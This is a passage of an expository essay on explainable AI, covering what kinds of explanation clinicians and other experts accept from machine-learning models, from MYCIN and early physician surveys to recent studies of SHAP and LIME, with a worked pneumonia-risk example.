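# What Kinds of Explanation Experts Accept from Machine Learning Systems

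## The three questions an explanation can answer

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. The name is about half a century old and first described work on expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, call the present work a second wave that followed the spread of machine learning. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace much of the field's growth to 2016, when the American defence research agency DARPA began to fund it and the European Union adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that gave people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions. The field has many audiences, including the engineers who build a model, the people who are refused a loan because of one, and the experts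 who take advice from one, such as doctors, auditors and fraud analysts. Most research on what these experts accept comes from medicine and may not apply to auditing.

### A model, a patient and a score

In older, rule-based software, programmers determine what the program predicts. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) explains that in machine learning they determine only how the program learns to predict. The dominant method, supervised learning, begins with past cases with recorded outcomes. For a model that predicts death from pneumonia, each case is a former patient, recorded as a row of features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, other illnesses) and a label for whether the patient died. Training adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the labels. The trained model then takes a new patient's features and returns an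 output.

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient with pneumonia a score of 67 out of 100, which its makers intend as a percentage chance of death. The patient has asthma, low blood oxygen, and high lactate. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and doctors treat a high value as a sign of severe illness. A 67% chance of death is high even for intensive care. *Lactate to albumin ratio as a determinant of intensive care unit admission* puts the death rate at 5 to 10% for hospital patients who caught their pneumonia outside the hospital, and at 30 to 54% for those who need intensive care. A doctor would ordinarily ask why the model gave this patient a 67.

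With some models, the doctor could work out by hand how the input leads to the output. A person can follow every step of a short table of points (so many for age, so many for low oxygen) in a reasonable time, which makes it transparent in the strict sense that Lipton (2016) sets out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A deep neural network, by contrast, passes the input through many layers of simple units. Beisbart and Räz point out that even scientists who know the parameters do not understand the network, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to anything recognisable in the data.

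A black-box model is one whose steps a person cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin applies the label both to models that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to models whose owners keep them secret. Lipton notes that even a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

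A hospital might choose a black-box model for the reasons Liao and Varshney list: better performance on the data at hand, less manual data preparation, and the availability of ready-made products. Rudin disputes the performance claim for data with structured, meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained far more by interpreting the results and repairing the data. Lactate, oxygen and asthma are also structured, meaningful features, so a pneumonia model may not need to be opaque. Rudin accepts that neural networks perform better on images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models too.

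### Three questions in one "why"

The doctor may want to know what in the model produced the score, which is the model question. A true answer describes a calculation in which the lactate value raised the score and the oxygen value raised it further. Or the doctor may want to know what in the patient's body makes death likely, which is the world question. A true answer describes an infection that keeps oxygen out of the blood, and organs that are running short of it. Or the doctor may doubt the score and want grounds for believing it, which is the grounds question. A good answer could be a track record showing that about two in three of the earlier patients whom the model scored near 67 died.

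Part of this distinction dates back to 1965, when the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, separated why-questions that seek an explanation from those that seek reasons for a belief. Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do. Someone who hears "he must have died of a heart attack" and asks why has not yet accepted the claim and is asking for evidence. Similarly, the world question presupposes that the patient is in danger, while the grounds question does not. The model question presupposes only that the model returned 67, which nobody disputes. Hempel also held that an adequate explanation of a fact always supplies potential grounds for believing it. But grounds for believing a fact need not explain it. A thermometer, for example, gives excellent grounds for believing that a patient has a fever but does not explain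 the fever.

A true answer to one question can be a false answer to another. "Because the lactate is high" may be an accurate report of the model, but it reverses cause and effect in the patient's body. *Systematic review regarding metabolic profiling for improved pathophysiological understanding of disease* describes lactate as the end product of breaking down sugar without oxygen, a process that speeds up when oxygen supply falls short of demand. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Roles of Procalcitonin and Other Tools in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* likewise treats high lactate as a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues and a marker of a severe course. The lactate is mostly a symptom of the oxygen shortage, so a treatment that cleared it from the blood without improving the oxygen supply would lower the model's score but leave the patient in much the same danger.

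The model may well subtract points for asthma, as a real pneumonia model did because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. "Asthma lowered the score" would then be true of the model, but "asthma protects this patient's lungs" would be false. Conversely, "the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood" is true of the patient, but it is wrong as an account of a model that gives the oxygen reading almost no weight.

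The answer to the grounds question comes mainly from validation, which means testing a system's accuracy and effects on many cases without asking how it works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which developers measure the model's error on known data, part of it held back from training, and use that figure to estimate the error in practice. The estimate can be badly wrong, because patients may change over time or the model may have exploited some accidental regularity in the old data. The same paper adds that ordinary people who are subject to a model's decisions cannot be expected to run such tests, and a doctor at the bedside is hardly better placed, so someone else must already have run them.

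An answer to the model question can serve as grounds only with evidence from outside the model. The fact that lactate raised the score supports the score only if lactate deserves the weight the model gave it. *Hierarchical Capability in Distinguishing Severities of Sepsis via Serum Lactate*, a pooled analysis of studies of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), found that higher lactate goes with higher mortality, but warned doctors against relying on it too heavily to judge severity. A doctor who knows this would find the model's use of lactate sensible but would not know whether the score should be 67 or 45.

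Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, state the separation compactly. Let *f* be the real relation between patients' conditions and their deaths, *h* the trained model that approximates it, and *g* an explanation of *h*. A test of reliability compares the predictions of *h* with the outcomes that *f* produces. A test of the explanation compares *g* with *h*. Neither test uses the inner structure of *f*, so even perfect results on both cannot show that the model reaches its answers in the way that the disease kills patients. Showing that requires other knowledge, such as established physiology or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin write about scientific discovery, but the argument applies just as well to the pneumonia patient. In the lactate example, lactate would still be a symptom even if a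 model predicted deaths very well from it and an explanation reported this with complete accuracy.

### Forms of explanation, and ways to judge them

Nobody can follow a black box step by step, so most explanations of one are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model has given its output. Lipton observes that these explanations can be informative without showing how the model works, much as people give reasons for their actions without describing how their brains work.

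The best-known kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as positive numbers for lactate and low oxygen and perhaps a negative one for asthma. An evidence-citing explanation points to cases, records or documents that the reader can inspect, such as the laboratory report, a treatment guideline or the files of earlier patients. A causal explanation states what would change if something were different, and here the model question and the world question are easy to confuse. "If the doctors restored the oxygen supply, the patient's chances would improve" is about the world, while "If the lactate entry were normal, the score would be lower" is about the model, since changing the entry would not help the patient. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of this second kind that names a small change to the input that would have changed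 the output.

An explanation can be good in several ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because a person able to judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these tests rest on different assumptions and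 that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so how to measure faithfulness is still an open problem.

Verifiability is how far an explanation lets its reader check the output without trusting the system. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate it with a system that says a maze has a way through. To check this unaided, a person would have to solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it, and the effort grows only with the length of the path. However, a path that runs into a wall does not prove that no other path exists. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and it is low for the pneumonia patient's prediction because no explanation can confirm a 67% chance of a death that has not happened. The doctor can still check the inputs, including whether the lactate really was that high and whether the blood sample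 came from this patient.

Acceptance is an expert's willingness to treat an explanation as adequate or to act on the advice that comes with it. A doctor may find an explanation adequate and still reject the advice to move a patient to intensive care, or may follow the advice without reading the explanation. Readers therefore need to know which kind of acceptance a study measured to interpret its results. Neither kind is the same as appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

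### Two hard cases

An explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe the model. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a black-box model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because all three factors are correlated in the data, somebody could build a second model that uses race and reproduces the first model's predictions fairly well. As an explanation, the second model would match the outputs but misrepresent how the first model calculates them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all when a judge takes it to be the model's actual reasoning.

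The same problem can arise in a milder form with the pneumonia patient. An explanation might attribute the score of 67 to lactate and oxygen when most of the points came from a code for the ward that sent the patient. Any doctor would find this explanation plausible. The factors it mentions are medically relevant, and the score might even be accurate, but the explanation is unfaithful, so it fails on the model question. The harm comes later, when the doctor trusts the model at another hospital where the ward codes mean something else.

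How much an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible words in a text whenever its answer is right and punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights describe nothing in the model, but people would still make better decisions with them. Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness largely irrelevant to a decision about a single case, though they allow that it may help someone debug a model or predict how well it will generalise. That seems right for a maze, where the reader can check the proposed path by following it. It seems less convincing for a doctor who will see the same model's scores every day and cannot check any of them on the spot.

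The opposite case is an accurate explanation that no expert can use, such as a printout of every multiplication and addition by which the network arrived at 67. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that such a printout is still an explanation, because added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being one. Beisbart and Räz find this rather stipulative, since computer scientists would not be struggling to explain networks if explanations were so easy to produce. Whoever is right about the word "explanation", the printout is fully faithful on the definitions above but has almost no plausibility. Its verifiability is also poor, because rerunning the arithmetic on a computer would show only that the model returns 67, not that 67 is correct.

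One European lawsuit contains something close to both cases. An Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, as published by the legal archive BAILII, the Vienna court saw clear indications that the firm's account was contrary to the facts, because the information it gave the customer showed very good credit standing while the actual profiling had treated the customer as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling that followed. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the customer can understand, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed step-by-step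 description can fail for the same reason. A credit analyst could do more with a formula than the lay customer the court was protecting, but would understand the parameters of a large network no better than anyone else.

Afroogh and colleagues present these two failures as a paradox in which explanations of complex models are either faithful and incomprehensible or comprehensible and false. They are right that some mismatch between explanation and model has to remain, since, as Rudin argues, an explanation that matched a black box completely and that people could follow would make the black box unnecessary. But that does not mean every mismatch makes an explanation useless. Jacovi and Goldberg, who also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, ask for a graded measure that would show when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps only for some kinds of input. Until such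 a measure exists, Rudin's arithmetic is a fair warning: an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor does not know which one.

### Where the categories overlap

An explanation can be both post-hoc and evidence-citing, because "post-hoc" describes when and how it arises and "evidence-citing" describes what it points to. Sorting explanations into these two groups and preferring the ones that cite evidence therefore does not work.

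After the model returns 67, a second procedure might search the training data and display five earlier patients who resemble this one. The doctor can open their files, so the explanation cites evidence. It is also post-hoc, because the search ran after the prediction and played no part in it. Lipton lists this method among the post-hoc ones. It finds the stored cases whose activity inside the network is nearest to that of the new case and shows them, much as doctors refer to case studies to support a treatment plan. Other models make the prediction itself by comparing the new case with stored cases, and Rudin counts this case-based reasoning among the interpretable designs. The patients such a model cites are the ones that produced the score, so its explanation cites evidence without being post-hoc.

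An expert who asks for "evidence instead of a post-hoc explanation" may therefore want material to inspect, an account of what the model actually did, or both. The five retrieved patients provide the material, but on the model question they show only which patients the network represents as similar. Their recorded outcomes bear on the grounds question, but how strongly depends on how the procedure selected the patients. Liao and Varshney describe a version that retrieves similar cases with the same predicted outcome. That search leaves out similar patients for whom the model predicted survival, whom a doctor who doubts the prediction would most want to see.

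## What experts say they want explained

A system can answer an expert's "why" with a trace or a justification. A trace reports the steps the system took to reach its output. A justification gives grounds for believing the output is right, whether or not the system used them. For the pneumonia patient with a score of 67, a trace would answer the model question and a justification the grounds question. Nobody can produce a readable trace of a large neural network, but the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s could print theirs in full, so their history gives some idea of how far an accurate trace satisfies an expert.

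### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes such a program as having a set of rules, a database of facts about the case, and an interpreter that decides which rule to try next. Each rule pairs a situation with an action. When the facts match the situation, the interpreter carries out the action, which usually adds a conclusion to the database for later rules to use. MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal, such as naming the organism. It looked for a rule that would help reach the goal, and asked the doctor if a fact the rule needed was missing.

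Every question MYCIN asked therefore had a rule behind it, which made explanations easy to produce. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe first added a RULE command as a debugging aid. It displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that the same rule in English would give a doctor a partial justification for the question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and had the program record its chain of goals. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the goal that rule served, and each further WHY moved up the chain until it reached the top goal. HOW moved down through the branches of the reasoning.

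Suppose such a program asks for a patient's age. If the doctor asks WHY, the program might show a rule that excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. If the doctor asks WHY again, it might reply that it is choosing a drug for the infection. Both answers accurately describe what the program is doing, but neither gives the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor needs that reason to judge when to break the rule, for instance when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other suitable drug is available.

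The project's members called the missing part "support knowledge", meaning the causes or associations that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. They credit William Clancey with identifying the problem, and they found it most severe in teaching, because a student does not already know the rules and needs more than a reminder. A specialist who sees the tetracycline rule supplies the reason from memory, so the same printout can be a justification for the specialist but only a trace for the student. The specialist can recall the reason because people wrote MYCIN's rules in medical terms, whereas the steps inside a neural network would not remind a specialist of anything.

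Traces had another use, which the computer scientist G. Anthony Gorry had pointed out in 1973. To improve a program, experts need to see the steps of a deduction and the facts it used, so that they can correct whichever is wrong. A justification written without regard to those steps would not help them do this. MYCIN also had trouble interpreting users' questions. The project's members found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier in the session.

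### The 1981 survey of physicians

MYCIN's designers had assumed that doctors would want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) checked this in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* with a questionnaire that 146 physicians completed. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on computing in medicine. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, a response rate of 41%. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

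The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with an average score of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second (1.14), followed by displaying an understanding of its own medical knowledge (0.99), making tests and treatments more cost-efficient (0.85), learning from experts (0.84) and displaying common sense (0.75). Simulating physicians' thought processes came seventh (0.64). Never making an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom, above only becoming the standard for acceptable medical practice. The course raised the registrants' demands overall but did not change their order, though only half of the registrants filled in the second questionnaire.

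The survey does not quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. The two statements about accuracy set perfection as the standard, and a doctor who knows that colleagues make mistakes could reject both and still care a great deal about the error rate. Teach and Shortliffe did not ask whether a system should be as accurate as a good specialist, or have physicians choose between a more accurate system and one that explained itself better.

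The survey also doesn't show what the physicians meant by "explain", since the statement they rated could equally describe a trace or a justification. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system "justify its advice" in understandable and persuasive terms, which is more specific than what the physicians endorsed.

### What a justification adds

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a model of argument that helps identify what MYCIN left out. An argument has a claim, the conclusion being argued for, and data, the facts offered in support. A warrant is the general statement that allows the step from the data to the claim, and backing is the evidence for trusting the warrant. In the tetracycline case, the claim is that this child should not have the drug, and the datum is that the child is six. The rule is the warrant, and the backing is medical knowledge about the drug and growing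 teeth.

MYCIN could display everything except the backing. A feature attribution for the pneumonia score gives only the data, such as the lactate and oxygen values, and a number for how much each one counted. The doctor has to supply both the warrant (patients with values like these often die) and the backing (studies that followed such patients).

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, used a model of argument to design a laboratory experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered traces, justifications and strategy explanations (descriptions of the overall plan behind what a program does and in what order). They defined acceptance as a change in the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations could make the advice more acceptable,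 and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

This is better evidence than the 1981 survey, because the auditors responded to actual explanations and the study separated the types. But 20 people is a small sample, and believing a conclusion more strongly is an improvement only if the conclusion is right. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Predicting a death from pneumonia fits that description. Gregor and Benbasat reach a similar view in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a review of empirical studies, mostly of rule-based systems. They argue that explanations which adequately justify the knowledge they offer, as Toulmin's model requires, should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust and acceptance.

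This is hard to apply to machine learning in practice. The people who write a rule for an expert system can also write down why the rule is sound. But training sets a neural network's parameters, so nobody has a reason for each one that the system could display. A justification for the network's output has to come from elsewhere, such as a medical guideline, a track record or another model.

### Preferences among current methods

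Recent studies usually show clinicians several explanations of a machine learning model's predictions and ask which they prefer. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, recruited 32 American clinicians through the freelance platform Upwork. Twenty-five were nurses and three were physicians. The model predicted from a patient's admission note whether the patient would die in hospital after entering intensive care. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

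- words that LIME, a feature attribution method, had highlighted in the note;
- words highlighted according to the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that control how it combines parts of a text;
- the three most similar earlier patients who had the outcome the model was predicting;
- a written rationale with reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

Fifteen participants ranked the written rationales first and 12 chose LIME. Nobody put the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. Similar patients came last for use in real clinical settings, yet more participants said they increased trust than said so of either LIME or the attention highlights. Hou and Wang take this as a sign that clinicians want evidence, and reasonably suggest combining rationales with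 retrieved cases, though they did not test the combination.

A separate language model wrote the top-rated rationales from the admission note and the predicted outcome. These rationales justified the prediction and could be sensible without describing anything the mortality model had done. The researchers had also removed obviously incorrect or irrelevant content beforehand, so participants were rating good examples of such rationales.

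Feature attribution did better in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems looked at five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. For each patient, they saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule giving conditions sufficient for the prediction, and rated from −2 to +2 whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction. Attribution averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30.

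Attribution also scored highest on understanding, but the margins were small. When participants rated each type in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see several types together. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attribution first, which is fair advice for choosing among these three types. The study did not include similar patients, cited documents or written rationales, so it doesn't show how attribution compares with them.

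The clearest support for attribution comes from interviews in Germany with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*). They discussed a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Everyone saw the same patient and prediction with three explanations: a bar chart from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs; a table of counterfactuals; and a short rule based on two laboratory values. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked its colours and bars, and several said they could take it in quickly. The counterfactual table took longer to read, and six people mistook its rows for measurements over time.

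Ten of the 15 also said that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist was pleased to see that a blood marker of strain on the heart had counted most, as expected. But ten participants criticised the two-value rule for being too simple or adding little, and one said, "I already knew that." Participants seem to have valued confirmation of what they knew only as part of a fuller picture. Part of the chart's appeal was therefore its plausibility. A chart that attributed the prediction to something strange might have been just as faithful to the model but much less popular.

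A wider literature review also found no single best method overall. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that analyze medical images. Eighteen of the studies explicitly asked participants to compare or rank methods, and 14 of these found a clear preference.

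The preferences differed, however. In one study participants chose SHAP 58% of the time. Others favoured explanations in terms of clinical concepts over heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model. The largest study found that counterfactual images beat two attribution methods, but its 118 participants were not experts. Radiologists in another study disliked every method they saw for prostate scans. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

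These results conflict less than they appear to, because each study could only favour a method it had included, and the methods were applied to different kinds of data. A SHAP chart of laboratory values shows measurements that cardiologists discuss every day, whereas an attention map of a note may highlight prepositions and a heat map of a scan may only colour a region. Experts seem to favour explanations that use their own professional vocabulary, give enough detail to be informative and take little effort to read. Like MYCIN's rules, such explanations let specialists fill in the warrant and backing. This interpretation is based on several small studies, nearly all of them from medicine.

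### Clinicians who asked for accuracy first

Some clinicians say they do not need to know how a system works. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians who read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not mind whether they understood how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Several compared clinical judgement to a black box, since an experienced reader relies partly on instinct. An emergency doctor said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less", because staff already had too much to deal with.

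The 1981 survey asked about something different, so this finding may not contradict it. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as the ability to understand every step an algorithm takes to produce its output. Few doctors in a busy emergency department would want to read such a complete trace. Teach and Shortliffe had asked only whether a system should be able to explain its decisions. The British clinicians were also imagining a system with guaranteed accuracy, which they did not have. Most of them distrusted the readings that current machines print on tracings, and some had learned early in their training to ignore them.

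The same clinicians liked a display that coloured the relevant part of the tracing to show whether an interval between heartbeat signals was normal or prolonged. They seemed to care much less that an explainable, rule-based method had produced the colours. A coloured interval is useful because the doctor can check the result by measuring that part of the tracing, without any interest in the algorithm. One clinician, though, said that highlighting automatically "adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Colour in the right place shows that the system responded to that part of the tracing, but the system could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians often treat such highlights as reassurance and seldom change a patient's management because of them.

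A few participants in the British study still wanted explainable algorithms, so that they could learn the system's weaknesses or reassure patients that doctors understood their machines. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 mostly interview-based studies and found that health professionals mainly wanted to know which features had mattered and why the system had reached its result for the individual patient. They also wanted the system to fit into their working routine. A doctor can want all of this and still consider accuracy more important.

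### Whether disagreement prompts the request

Experts might want an explanation mainly when the advice conflicts with their own view. We would expect this from Hempel's distinction between the two kinds of why-question, since people ask for grounds when they have not yet accepted a claim. Gregor and Benbasat's review lists perceiving an anomaly as one of the circumstances in which explanations matter to users. Liu and colleagues describe a Greek survey in which medical staff and students rated the diagnostic information, its certainty and the reasoning behind it as very important, particularly when their own diagnosis conflicted with the system's.

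Individual clinicians describe the same thing. One of the German cardiologists wanted to add the counterfactuals, and even the rule, whenever the SHAP chart was not immediately convincing. A junior doctor in the British study remembered a machine printing the name of a serious type of heart attack at the top of a tracing. The doctor could not find any sign of it and was terrified. An explanation that pointed to a part of the tracing would have given the doctor something to check.

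Besides disagreement, Gregor and Benbasat list two other reasons for seeking an explanation, which are wanting to learn and needing a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving a problem. Several German participants wanted the SHAP chart on screen by default, including for routine follow-ups. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* adds responsibility as a reason. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do with a recommendation, so they need to understand its basis even when they agree with it.

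Some evidence suggests that experts most want an explanation when they disagree with the system, but it is limited. None of the studies described here varied whether the system agreed with the expert and then recorded who asked for an explanation. Brown and colleagues' study could not have found an effect of disagreement, because the model rated all five patients as high risk and an expert clinician had checked that they would look high-risk to a reader.

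If the pattern is real, a system that shows explanations only on request will mostly show them for advice that experts already doubt, and an expert who has made the same mistake as the system won't ask for one. Showing every explanation automatically would avoid this, but it would give more reading to the emergency doctor who wanted to know less. Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically where they are relatively unobtrusive, and otherwise providing a link that takes little effort to follow.

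### What a stated preference can show

Experts' preferences are worth collecting because an explanation can help only if someone reads it. Gregor and Benbasat conclude that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to obtain. Interviews also reveal faults that a technical test would miss, such as a table that readers mistake for a time series. When 12 of 15 heart specialists and nurses prefer a chart to a table, a designer has good reason to start with the chart.

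An expert's preference for an explanation is much weaker evidence that the expert has understood it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of output from explainable systems. Their understanding varied considerably between types, and they often overestimated how well they had understood. The trust and understanding ratings in Brown and colleagues' study are also self-assessments. A preference also cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, since Hou and Wang's rationales were popular even though they were written separately.

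Experts can also like an explanation and still fail to catch a bad prediction. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The clinicians preferred SHAP to the two other explanation methods. By design, half of the predictions contradicted the hospital's actual decision, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they accepted at least 72% of the incorrect ones. Some of those cases were probably borderline, and the study had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the agreement.

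## Feature attribution and what it can support

SHAP charts, LIME highlights and heat maps, which appeared in several of the preference studies, are all feature attributions. Each method defines an input's share in the output differently, so two methods can produce different charts for the same patient without either chart containing a mistake. A large number on a chart doesn't mean that changing the input would change the score.

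Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model starts from 10 points, adds 20 for high lactate, 20 for low oxygen and another 20 if both are abnormal, and subtracts 3 for asthma. The patient has all three conditions, so the score is 10 + 20 + 20 + 20 − 3 = 67. A model this simple doesn't need an explanation method, but its known formula lets us check each method's output.

### How LIME explains one case

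Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one for inputs close to the case in question. LIME never looks inside the original model, so it works with any model that accepts an input and returns an output. It has five steps:

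1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can recognise, each of which can be present or absent. These might be the words of a text, patches of an image or, here, the patient's three findings.
2. Create variations of the case by removing components at random.
3. Run the original model on each variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original case.
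5. Fit a weighted sum of a few components to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest variations count most. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

LIME fits a simple model *g* by minimising Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where *f* is the original model and *z* is a variation. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the case, and σ controls how quickly the weight shrinks as D grows.

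Each of the patient's three findings can be present or absent, which makes eight versions of the patient. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting sum gives lactate 30 points, oxygen 30 and asthma −3. If only the patient and the three nearest versions count, each with one finding removed, it gives 40, 40 and −3. Lactate rises to 40 because it adds 20 points in this model when oxygen is normal and 40 when oxygen is low, and the version with only the lactate finding removed still has low oxygen. The choice of which versions to count, a technical setting the doctor never sees, can therefore raise lactate's number by a third.

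Real cases have far too many variations to test them all, so LIME tests a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points to this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations, in addition to any uncertainty about the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME on models that used at most ten words per product review, so they knew which words it should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the important inputs of a simple model, but the test did not measure how accurately it weighted them.

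Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, removing patches will not reveal why, because the tone belongs to the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well. But LIME can measure how poorly the sum fits, and a designer could show that figure next to the explanation.

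### How Shapley values divide a score

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to models by treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff.

A reference patient with none of the three findings scores 10. Adding the real patient's findings one at a time shows how much each one changes the score. High lactate adds 20 points if it comes before low oxygen and 40 if it comes after, because having both adds another 20. The three findings can be added in six orders, and lactate comes before oxygen in three of them, so its average contribution is 30. Oxygen also averages 30, by the same reasoning. Asthma subtracts 3 in every order. The three values add up to 57, the difference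 between the reference patient's score of 10 and the real patient's score of 67.

The general formula for feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, and the sum runs over all such sets. The value v(S) is the score when only the features in *S* have the patient's values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets of features, so software usually estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly.

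The main theoretical argument for SHAP is a uniqueness result. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the numbers and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

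These are sensible conditions for dividing a score, and anyone who prefers another method has to say which one to give up. The narrow LIME fit, for example, gave 40, 40 and −3, which add up to 77, although the patient scores only 57 points above the reference patient. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values, so the two methods are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. But none of the three conditions concerns what happens when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

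### What to put in place of a missing value

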